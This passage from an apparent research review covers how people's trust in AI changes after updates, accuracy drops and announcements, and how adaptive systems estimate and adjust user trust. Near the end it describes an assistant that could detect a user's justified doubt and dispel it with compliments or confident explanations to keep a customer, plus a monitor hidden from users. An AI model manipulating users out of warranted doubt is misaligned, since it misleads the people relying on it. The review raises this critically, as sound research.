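| 900 of 1,000 right | Equally | 0.90 | 0.89 |
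| 90 of 100 right | Failures count three times | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 90 of 100 right | Old results fade | 0.86 | 0.63 |

If the AI never changes, it makes sense for trust to change more slowly as users gain experience, because 1,000 answers are better evidence than 20. After an update, however, most of the record describes a different system, and the most experienced users are the slowest to notice. Giving failures extra weight makes trust fall faster, but it also makes people trust a steady 90% accurate AI too little. Giving old results less weight mostly avoids that problem, though trust then swings more with chance runs of right or wrong answers. Li and Steyvers's learning rule also keeps trust from becoming slower to change, because its learning rates do not shrink with experience.

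Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, studied how people's stated expectations change. They re-analysed an experiment in which 240 people did ten trials each on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in these estimates with a benchmark that had the same form as the equal-weight model, but with a starting level and strength set for each person and task.

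On average, estimates moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.49). But 67% of the time they did not move at all, and when they did, the slope was 0.95. Selecting only the estimates that moved is bound to raise the slope, and people may have changed their minds by amounts too small to report, so these figures do not show that people learn ideally whenever they pay attention. Still, a researcher who sees a small average fall in trust after an update should check whether everyone's trust fell slightly or a few people's fell a lot.

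Participants who never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by about 30 percentage points at both the start and end of each task. Among those who did change them, the error shrank from about 31 points to 21.

The evidence that failures weigh more than successes is weaker. For surprises of the same size, a right answer was somewhat less likely than a wrong one to change a participant's estimate (odds ratio 0.88). Biswas and colleagues note that this could also be because people with high estimates had little room to raise them. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad news best fit 26% of the sets of ten estimates, but it allows either kind of news to count for more. In simulations, the researchers' method identified this model correctly only 40% of the time. The AI was not updated during the experiment, so the results concern learning from single successes and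 failures.

### Experiments in which the AI gets worse

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, found that a short run of errors can have lasting effects. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then saw the result. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, but after the tenth question one group saw five wrong answers in a row, all with high confidence.

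In the last 20 questions, this group judged the AI correctly almost as often as a control group that had seen no such run (90% compared with 92%). But they bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents in the control group. They had relearned how to judge the AI but were still less willing to risk money on it. A group that saw the AI give five right answers with low confidence also bet less than the control group, though the difference was smaller.

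The equal-weight model predicts a faster recovery than the bets show. By question 50, it predicts trust of 0.63 for the group that saw the errors and 0.69 for the control group, a gap of about 10%, while the bets differed by 22%. This is consistent with failures counting for more than successes, but there are other explanations. The five errors also gave people a reason to doubt the confidence scores, and the model doesn't account for that doubt. And a bet measures a participant's confidence in their own judgement, since they could win by correctly betting that the AI was wrong.

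Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a longer decline in accuracy and a possible remedy. At Paderborn University and online, 131 people either classified geometric shapes or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They worked alone first and then, at least a day later, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was about 90% accurate for three blocks of 24 images, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and returned to 90% for the last three. To test the remedy, the researchers told half of the participants to use the advice but to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

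The sceptical instruction made almost no difference. When the advice contradicted their earlier answer, participants in both groups switched to it about 74% of the time if it was right and 34% to 35% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a *d*′ of about 1.0 in both groups, although some people may have changed their minds since the first session regardless of the advice. On a combined measure of performance, participants given the instruction gained slightly less from right advice, and wrong advice did not clearly harm them less. They received the instruction only once, at the start, and the other group also knew that the AI could make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a warning that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance.

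Performance fell during the bad phase and then returned to its earlier level, so the temporary decline did not stop people from benefiting from good advice later. The effect on trust is less certain because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell after the decline, while the results section and conclusion report the opposite. The regression coefficients agree with the abstract when interpreted using the paper's own coding of the time points. A fall in trust would be much less surprising, but the ratings can't support either conclusion until someone resolves the contradiction.

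The paper reports that the first drop, from 90% to 75%, did not substantially affect the ratings, though it was larger than the drops many updates cause.

### Updates that users are not told about

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice a real change of model. They asked 252 people to use facial recognition software to identify soldiers and other sitters in American Civil War portraits. In each of eight trials, the software used either a 2017 model or a much better one from 2021, chosen at random. The old model returned an average of 378 possible matches per photograph and the new one 20. In the researchers' own tests, the old model found 54% of the correct matches and the new one 76%.

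After each trial, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous one. They were right 48.9% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it had not, so they could not detect changes and tended to say that the model had changed either way. This tendency explains why Mohanty and colleagues report that people were better at noticing a change than at noticing that the model had stayed the same. Almost every trial used a new photograph, which gave participants another obvious explanation for different results.

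Even so, participants rated the new model as more accurate, giving it an average of 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the old one. People's opinion of an AI can therefore follow its quality even when they don't know it has changed. Believing that the model had changed made participants scroll through about two more results but otherwise had little effect on what they did.

Mohanty and colleagues describe the improvement in team performance as minimal. Participants recognised 56% of the correct matches in the old model's results and 63% of those in the new model's, and were about equally likely to accept wrong matches from either model. However, these figures leave out correct matches that the software never showed. The old model found 54% of the correct matches, so if participants recognised 56% of those, the team identified roughly 30% of all correct matches. The same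 calculation gives about 48% for the new model. These estimates are rough because they combine averages from slightly different sets of searches, but the update probably helped more than the paper suggests.

### Announcements and trust repair

Announcing an update could in principle help users adjust their trust faster. In Guo and Yang's model, a bookkeeper who learns of an update could divide both α and β by ten. Trust would stay at 0.89 at first, but the bookkeeper would hold it less firmly, so after 20 answers at 50% accuracy it would fall to 0.63 instead of 0.83.

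People may not respond to announcements in this way. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying historical portraits, for two weeks after it added the new model. The users knew a new model was available but not how it differed, and they could switch between the two. Across 100 photographs, they preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. Some liked the new model's shorter lists, while others enjoyed browsing the longer ones. They also developed conflicting theories about which facial features each model used, and some thought the new model was faster, although both took the same time. Mohanty and colleagues did not score the accuracy of the identifications, so it is unclear whether users chose the better model for each photograph.

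An announcement can also raise trust directly. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people judged whether a simulated AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. Half the items were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat. The others were obscure animals or shapes invented for the study, so participants could spot the AI's errors only on the familiar items. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten, and participants completed a trust questionnaire after each set.

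When accuracy dropped by 60 percentage points, trust on a seven-point scale fell by 0.74 points for shapes and 0.70 for animals. Trust sensitivity, the change in trust relative to the change in accuracy, was therefore only about 0.2. Inertia may partly explain this low sensitivity.

Before the last ten items, some participants received a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated, while others received no message. The AI improved equally for everyone, but people who read about the update ended with trust about 0.7 points higher than people who received no message. They also trusted the AI more than they had at the beginning. An apology was also fairly effective, but a promise made little difference and a denial was no more effective than no message.

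In this experiment, the announcement moved people's trust in the right direction because the AI had improved. A version in which the message appeared but accuracy stayed at 20% would show how long a false claim of improvement can sustain trust. The message also came with a six-second pause to make it more believable, so the words alone may be less effective.

Participants in Pareek and colleagues' study used the AI's performance on familiar items to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones. Their odds of agreeing with the AI on an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. This inference is reasonable only if the AI is about as accurate on both kinds of item. In the bookkeeper example, update A would make the inference misleading, because the assistant became worse on the familiar questions and better on the unfamiliar ones. Nor did it help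 participants judge single answers, since they were right about the unfamiliar items only half the time, no better than guessing.

Showing users what has changed is probably more useful than telling them that something has changed. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people train an agent in a simple computer game where it collected coloured balls and avoided lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then replaced it with whichever of several ready-made versions best matched their corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that the replacement could be worse overall.

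One group only received a notice of each update. The other three groups watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the versions play on the board where they had given their corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. Showing the board with the largest score difference best helped people tell whether an update had improved the agent, especially when it had made the agent worse. Otherwise, people tended to assume that their feedback had helped. The researchers measured trust only after the fifth round, when participants rated the agent and decided whether it should play for a bonus on their behalf, so we can't tell from the experiment how trust changed with each update.

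For the bookkeeper's assistant, the equivalent would be a release note with examples of depreciation questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. To write it, the developer would need a set of questions with known answers, just as the researchers needed a scoring rule to find the most revealing board in the game.

### Five weeks with an AI teammate

Most of these experiments lasted only one or two sessions. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams who worked with the same AI teammate in five weekly sessions of about ten minutes. The AI joined each team's chat on its own initiative. In nine teams it challenged quick agreement, and in eight it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions. The researchers left one session out of the analysis because of a technical fault.

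Students rated the supportive AI as less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some described it as a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Teams with the supportive AI at first reported worse collaboration than the others, but reported better collaboration by the last session analysed. A researcher who studied only the first week would have concluded that the supportive AI was worse on both measures. Teams that found the supportive AI less helpful improved more, so its support may not have caused the improvement. Nixon and colleagues suggest that these teams may have bonded over having to cope with the AI.

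Helpfulness ratings changed from week to week, and students' trust in AI before the study did not predict them. They rose in sessions where the AI wrote more. Nixon and colleagues interpret this as students continually adjusting their opinion to the AI's behaviour, and there was no sign that earlier impressions carried over. The students were rating how helpful the AI had been in a session, not predicting how reliable it would be, so this does not necessarily contradict the inertia in Guo and Yang's model. The amount an AI writes is also a poor measure of its quality.

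The researchers revised the AI after the first session, relaxing the limits on both roles and changing how it decided when to speak. Because they did this for all teams at once, the comparison between the two roles is still fair. But no team kept the original version, so the study can't isolate the effect of the revision. The researchers also did not measure team accuracy or give a trust questionnaire repeatedly. Doing both, and leaving some teams on the old version, would show whether users' trust adjusts to an update over weeks of ordinary use.

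## AI that adjusts to the user's trust

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed an AI and measured how people's trust changed. An adaptive system instead estimates how much the user trusts it, and adjusts its own behaviour when that trust looks too high or too low.

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant is right on 90% of depreciation questions but only 50% of questions about new tax rules. An adaptive version would repeat four steps:

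1. Estimate the bookkeeper's trust from a rating, or from how often they have accepted its recent answers.
2. Compare the estimate with the assistant's expected accuracy on this kind of question.
3. Intervene if the two are too far apart, for instance by giving a reason why a tax answer may be wrong.
4. Measure trust again after the bookkeeper decides, and use the new estimate for the next question.

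The last step makes this a feedback loop. Each estimate partly reflects the system's own earlier interventions, so an early mistake can affect all later estimates and interventions.

### Adjusting to trust ratings

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 problems and a simulated AI adviser. Each problem followed the judge–advisor procedure. The AI's advice came with a confidence score, and participants saw the correct answer at the end of each problem. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task, and this rating determined how the AI behaved on the next problem.

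Lay participants answered two-option science questions, and medical doctors diagnosed synthetic patients from a list of symptoms, choosing from four options. Working alone, the lay participants were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. Most participants used an AI with well-calibrated confidence that was right 71% of the time, but some lay participants used an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time. Each group had 30 lay participants or 20 doctors.

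A preliminary study without interventions showed why the ratings might be useful. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across trust levels, ratings correlated with switch rates at 0.80 to 0.95, far above the average of 0.15 in earlier research on individuals. The difference is probably in large part because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged all the decisions at each trust level before calculating the correlation.

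In the main experiments, the AI added a supporting explanation to its next answer when the rating was 4 or lower. When the rating was 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For a patient with suspected laryngitis, for example, the AI's counter-explanation was that the location of the pain could suggest tonsillitis. The table shows the changes compared with an AI that never adapted.

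| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

Total inappropriate reliance is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. The figures cover only cases where the participant disagreed with the AI and had low trust (first column) or high trust (second column). Across all disagreements, the benefit of counter-explanations was smaller.

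Giving an explanation every time worked less well. Doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations. Among lay participants with the overconfident AI, those who always saw counter-explanations did worse when their trust was high than those who got no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. In another experiment, people whose AI gave both kinds of explanation, each at the appropriate trust level, made the most accurate decisions overall.

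Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could respond to an answer that came with an explanation. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without an explanation also reduced inappropriate reliance at high trust. At low trust, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. The message was untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning.

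The results were similar with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 60 lay participants. At low or high trust, accuracy was 67.8% with the adaptive version and 58.4% without it. The adaptive version also led to less under-reliance at low trust (44.4% vs. 65.1%) and less over-reliance at high trust (42.4% vs. 56.4%).

These gains are based on few people, because in most groups fewer than ten participants had enough disagreements at low or high trust for the researchers to calculate an individual over-reliance or under-reliance rate. The experiments also gave immediate feedback on every answer, so the gains were measured only under that condition.

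The system also skipped the second step of the loop, because it compared trust with fixed cut-offs instead of the AI's accuracy. Suppose the bookkeeper is right 70% of the time when working alone and gives a trust rating of 10 to an assistant that is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, only the assistant will be right on about 28 of 100 two-option questions, and only the bookkeeper will be right on about 4. If a counter-explanation made the bookkeeper reject a fifth of the assistant's answers in these disagreements, whether right or wrong, the bookkeeper would lose about six correct decisions and gain about one. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much better than the user.

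### Detecting trust from choices

Asking for a rating after every decision would annoy most users. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, instead infer trust from whether people do a task themselves or leave it to the AI. Their definitions use four probabilities of success:

over-trust: *T* > *S* and *H* > *A*

under-trust: *T* < *S* and *H* < *A*

*A* is the AI's actual chance of success, and *T* is the user's estimate of it. *H* is the user's actual chance of success, and *S* is the user's estimate of that. The method assumes that a user who hands the AI a task believes the AI is better at it (*T* > *S*). The system then only has to work out whether the AI actually is better (*A* > *H*).

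By this definition, a user can overestimate the AI without over-trusting it. For example, a user who is right 50% of the time alone is still correct to hand the task to an AI that is right 60% of the time, even if they think it is right 90% of the time.

Okamura and Yamada tested the method with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between automatic inspection and looking at the image themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints. Then a storm began, and its accuracy fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen always showed the automatic inspection's current reliability.

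During the storm, the system detected over-trust if a participant chose automatic inspection and had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. It then gave one of four cues: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon face on the drone, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A control group got no cues. The table covers the 116 people who inspected enough checkpoints, out of 194 who started.

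| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon face | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people kept relying on the drone even though the indicator showed that it had become unreliable. The written message clearly increased manual inspection and raised the team's *d*′ for detecting potholes from 0.38 to 0.92. The differences in accuracy between the five groups could be due to chance, but the advantage of the written message is about what one would expect from the rates of manual inspection. Participants were right in roughly 88% of manual inspections during the storm, which implies accuracies of about 74% with the message and 58% without a cue.

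The experiment cannot show whether the message changed anyone's trust, because participants did not fill in a trust questionnaire and some may simply have obeyed a message that criticised their choice. The system also didn't have to determine that manual inspection was better, because the researchers controlled the weather and had designed the task that way.

A doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020), reports two more experiments. In one, the weather changed twice, and the written message appeared for under-trust as well as over-trust. The table shows how often the 70 participants chose manual inspection in each period.

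| Weather | Cues | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

People given cues responded more to the weather. The evidence that they found potholes more reliably is weaker. In the good–bad–good sequence, *d*′ in bad weather was 1.25 with cues and 1.12 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

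In the other experiment, 32 people flew a drone along a course and could take over from its autopilot at any time. The drone averaged 2.39 metres from the centre of the course with cues and 3.51 metres without (*p* = 0.06). The autopilot alone averaged 2.72 metres, and a separate group flying manually averaged 3.06. On these averages, people with cues did better than either the autopilot or manual control alone, and people without cues did worse than both.

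### Person and machine adapting to each other

Both methods adjust the machine's behaviour to correct the person. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) propose that the person and the machine should keep adjusting to each other. The machine would lower excessive expectations (dampening) and rebuild trust that had fallen too low (repair). It would also assess how far to rely on the person.

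"Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams" proposes a model that includes "relationship equity", the running total of helpful and harmful acts between the partners. In passive calibration, each partner predicts how trustworthy the other is and corrects the prediction after they work together. In active calibration, a partner tries to influence that prediction and correction.

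For the bookkeeper, this could mean that the assistant learns which tax questions they usually get right and asks for their view on those, while the bookkeeper learns where to check the assistant. De Visser and colleagues illustrate parts of the model with earlier studies but do not test it as a whole. In one of these studies, people who learned that one of four drones was faulty also checked the other three more often, although those were always right, which shows why broad adjustments are risky. A warning about tax answers could similarly lower trust in depreciation answers that deserve it.

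### How the loop can fail

A system that infers trust from choices can misread people's motives. A driver who turns on the autopilot to read a book may know that it drives worse than they do, but the drone method would classify the choice as over-trust. Okamura suggests including how much the user values each outcome, but has not tested this.

Inferring trust from the AI's track record is also difficult. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods, including the AI's accuracy on the last five problems and a running score similar to Guo and Yang's trust model. The best had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings, and none had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting low or high trust. If trust is low at 20 of 100 moments, a system with an F1 score of 0.5 might flag 20 moments and be wrong about half of them.

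The estimate of the AI's trustworthiness can be wrong too. In Ding and colleagues' chatbot system, the benchmark-based estimate started at 0.925, while users' estimated trust started at 0.66 on average. All 15 sessions therefore began in a state of "under-trust", before users had seen any answers. In this state, the design called for a message telling users that the system performed well in general and that they could rely on it.

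Users may also learn to ignore frequent prompts. Under Ding and colleagues' thresholds, 103 of 144 steps required an intervention. When a warning about over-trust appeared on its own, the user's estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. In the first drone experiment, the written message appeared 45% of the time at the tenth checkpoint but only 7% of the time at the fifteenth, because people had changed their behaviour. Many people apparently disregarded the cartoon face, which appeared 47% of the time at the tenth checkpoint and 63% at the fifteenth.

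Cues that appear less often may hold people's attention better. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a method that predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue, and uses those predictions to decide when to show one. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), people rated an assistant as less dependable and less benevolent when it offered help at the wrong moments.

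A system that can detect doubt could use this ability to remove justified doubt. If the bookkeeper became suspicious of the assistant's tax answers, which are wrong half the time, the assistant could respond with compliments or a confident explanation. A developer who wanted to keep the bookkeeper as a customer would have a reason to allow this. De Visser and colleagues include attempts to "hamper" calibration in their model.

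Srinivasan and Thomason warn against such manipulation and recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust. Okamura instead assigns the monitoring to a separate "trust calibration AI" that users do not know about, and argues that trust in the monitor is therefore not an issue. But the monitor could still be untrustworthy, and users who don't know it exists cannot question it.

### Fixed interfaces also shape trust

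A fixed interface also influences users' trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported an answer, and in which explanations increased reliance without improving decisions. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a research assistant with and without notes linking its claims to evidence. The notes lowered trust but did not detectably change reliance. Without measuring trust, a developer who always shows citations may not know whether they raise or lower it.

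This is a good argument for measuring trust, but not necessarily for adjusting the AI to each user. The developer could measure trust in a trial, choose the best interface and keep it fixed. An outside tester could then examine the same interface that every user gets, whereas an adaptive assistant may behave differently with a doubtful user than with a confident tester. However, Srinivasan and Thomason's results suggest that an explanation that helps at one level of trust can do harm when everyone sees it all the time.

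### Evaluating an adaptive system

To judge an adaptive system, an evaluator needs measures other than the trust estimate that controls it: a trust questionnaire that the system does not use, questions with known answers, and separate counts of how often people follow right and wrong advice. In Ding and colleagues' system, correcting an answer automatically raised the estimate of the AI's trustworthiness. Corrections therefore narrowed the gap between estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust, even though the user's estimated trust also rose in three of them.

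Comparing people only when their trust is low can also mislead, because the system affects who is in that group. Suppose half of the doubtful bookkeepers accept 60% of correct advice and the other half accept 30%, an average of 45%. Explanations raise these rates to 70% and 40%, and the first half soon stop giving low trust ratings. At low trust, the evaluator would then find an acceptance rate of 40% with the adaptive system and 45% without it, even though everyone had improved. The bias can also make a system look better than it is. Comparing everyone assigned to each version over the whole session avoids this problem.

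An evaluator can test whether interventions work by having the system intervene in a random half of the cases where it detects a problem. Ding and colleagues chose when to intervene, and 8 of their 21 interventions came within two steps of a drop in trust, when trust might have recovered anyway. They recommend randomising the type and timing of interventions. Comparison groups that never get interventions, always get them or get them at random times would show whether adapting to trust adds any benefit.

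The evaluator should also test the same adaptive system with a good AI and a poor one. If the system raises trust in both, it is increasing trust rather than calibrating it. Finally, the evaluator can switch the interventions off and keep measuring. People who have learned when to rely on the AI should continue to choose well, while those who were only following the prompts will probably return to their old habits.
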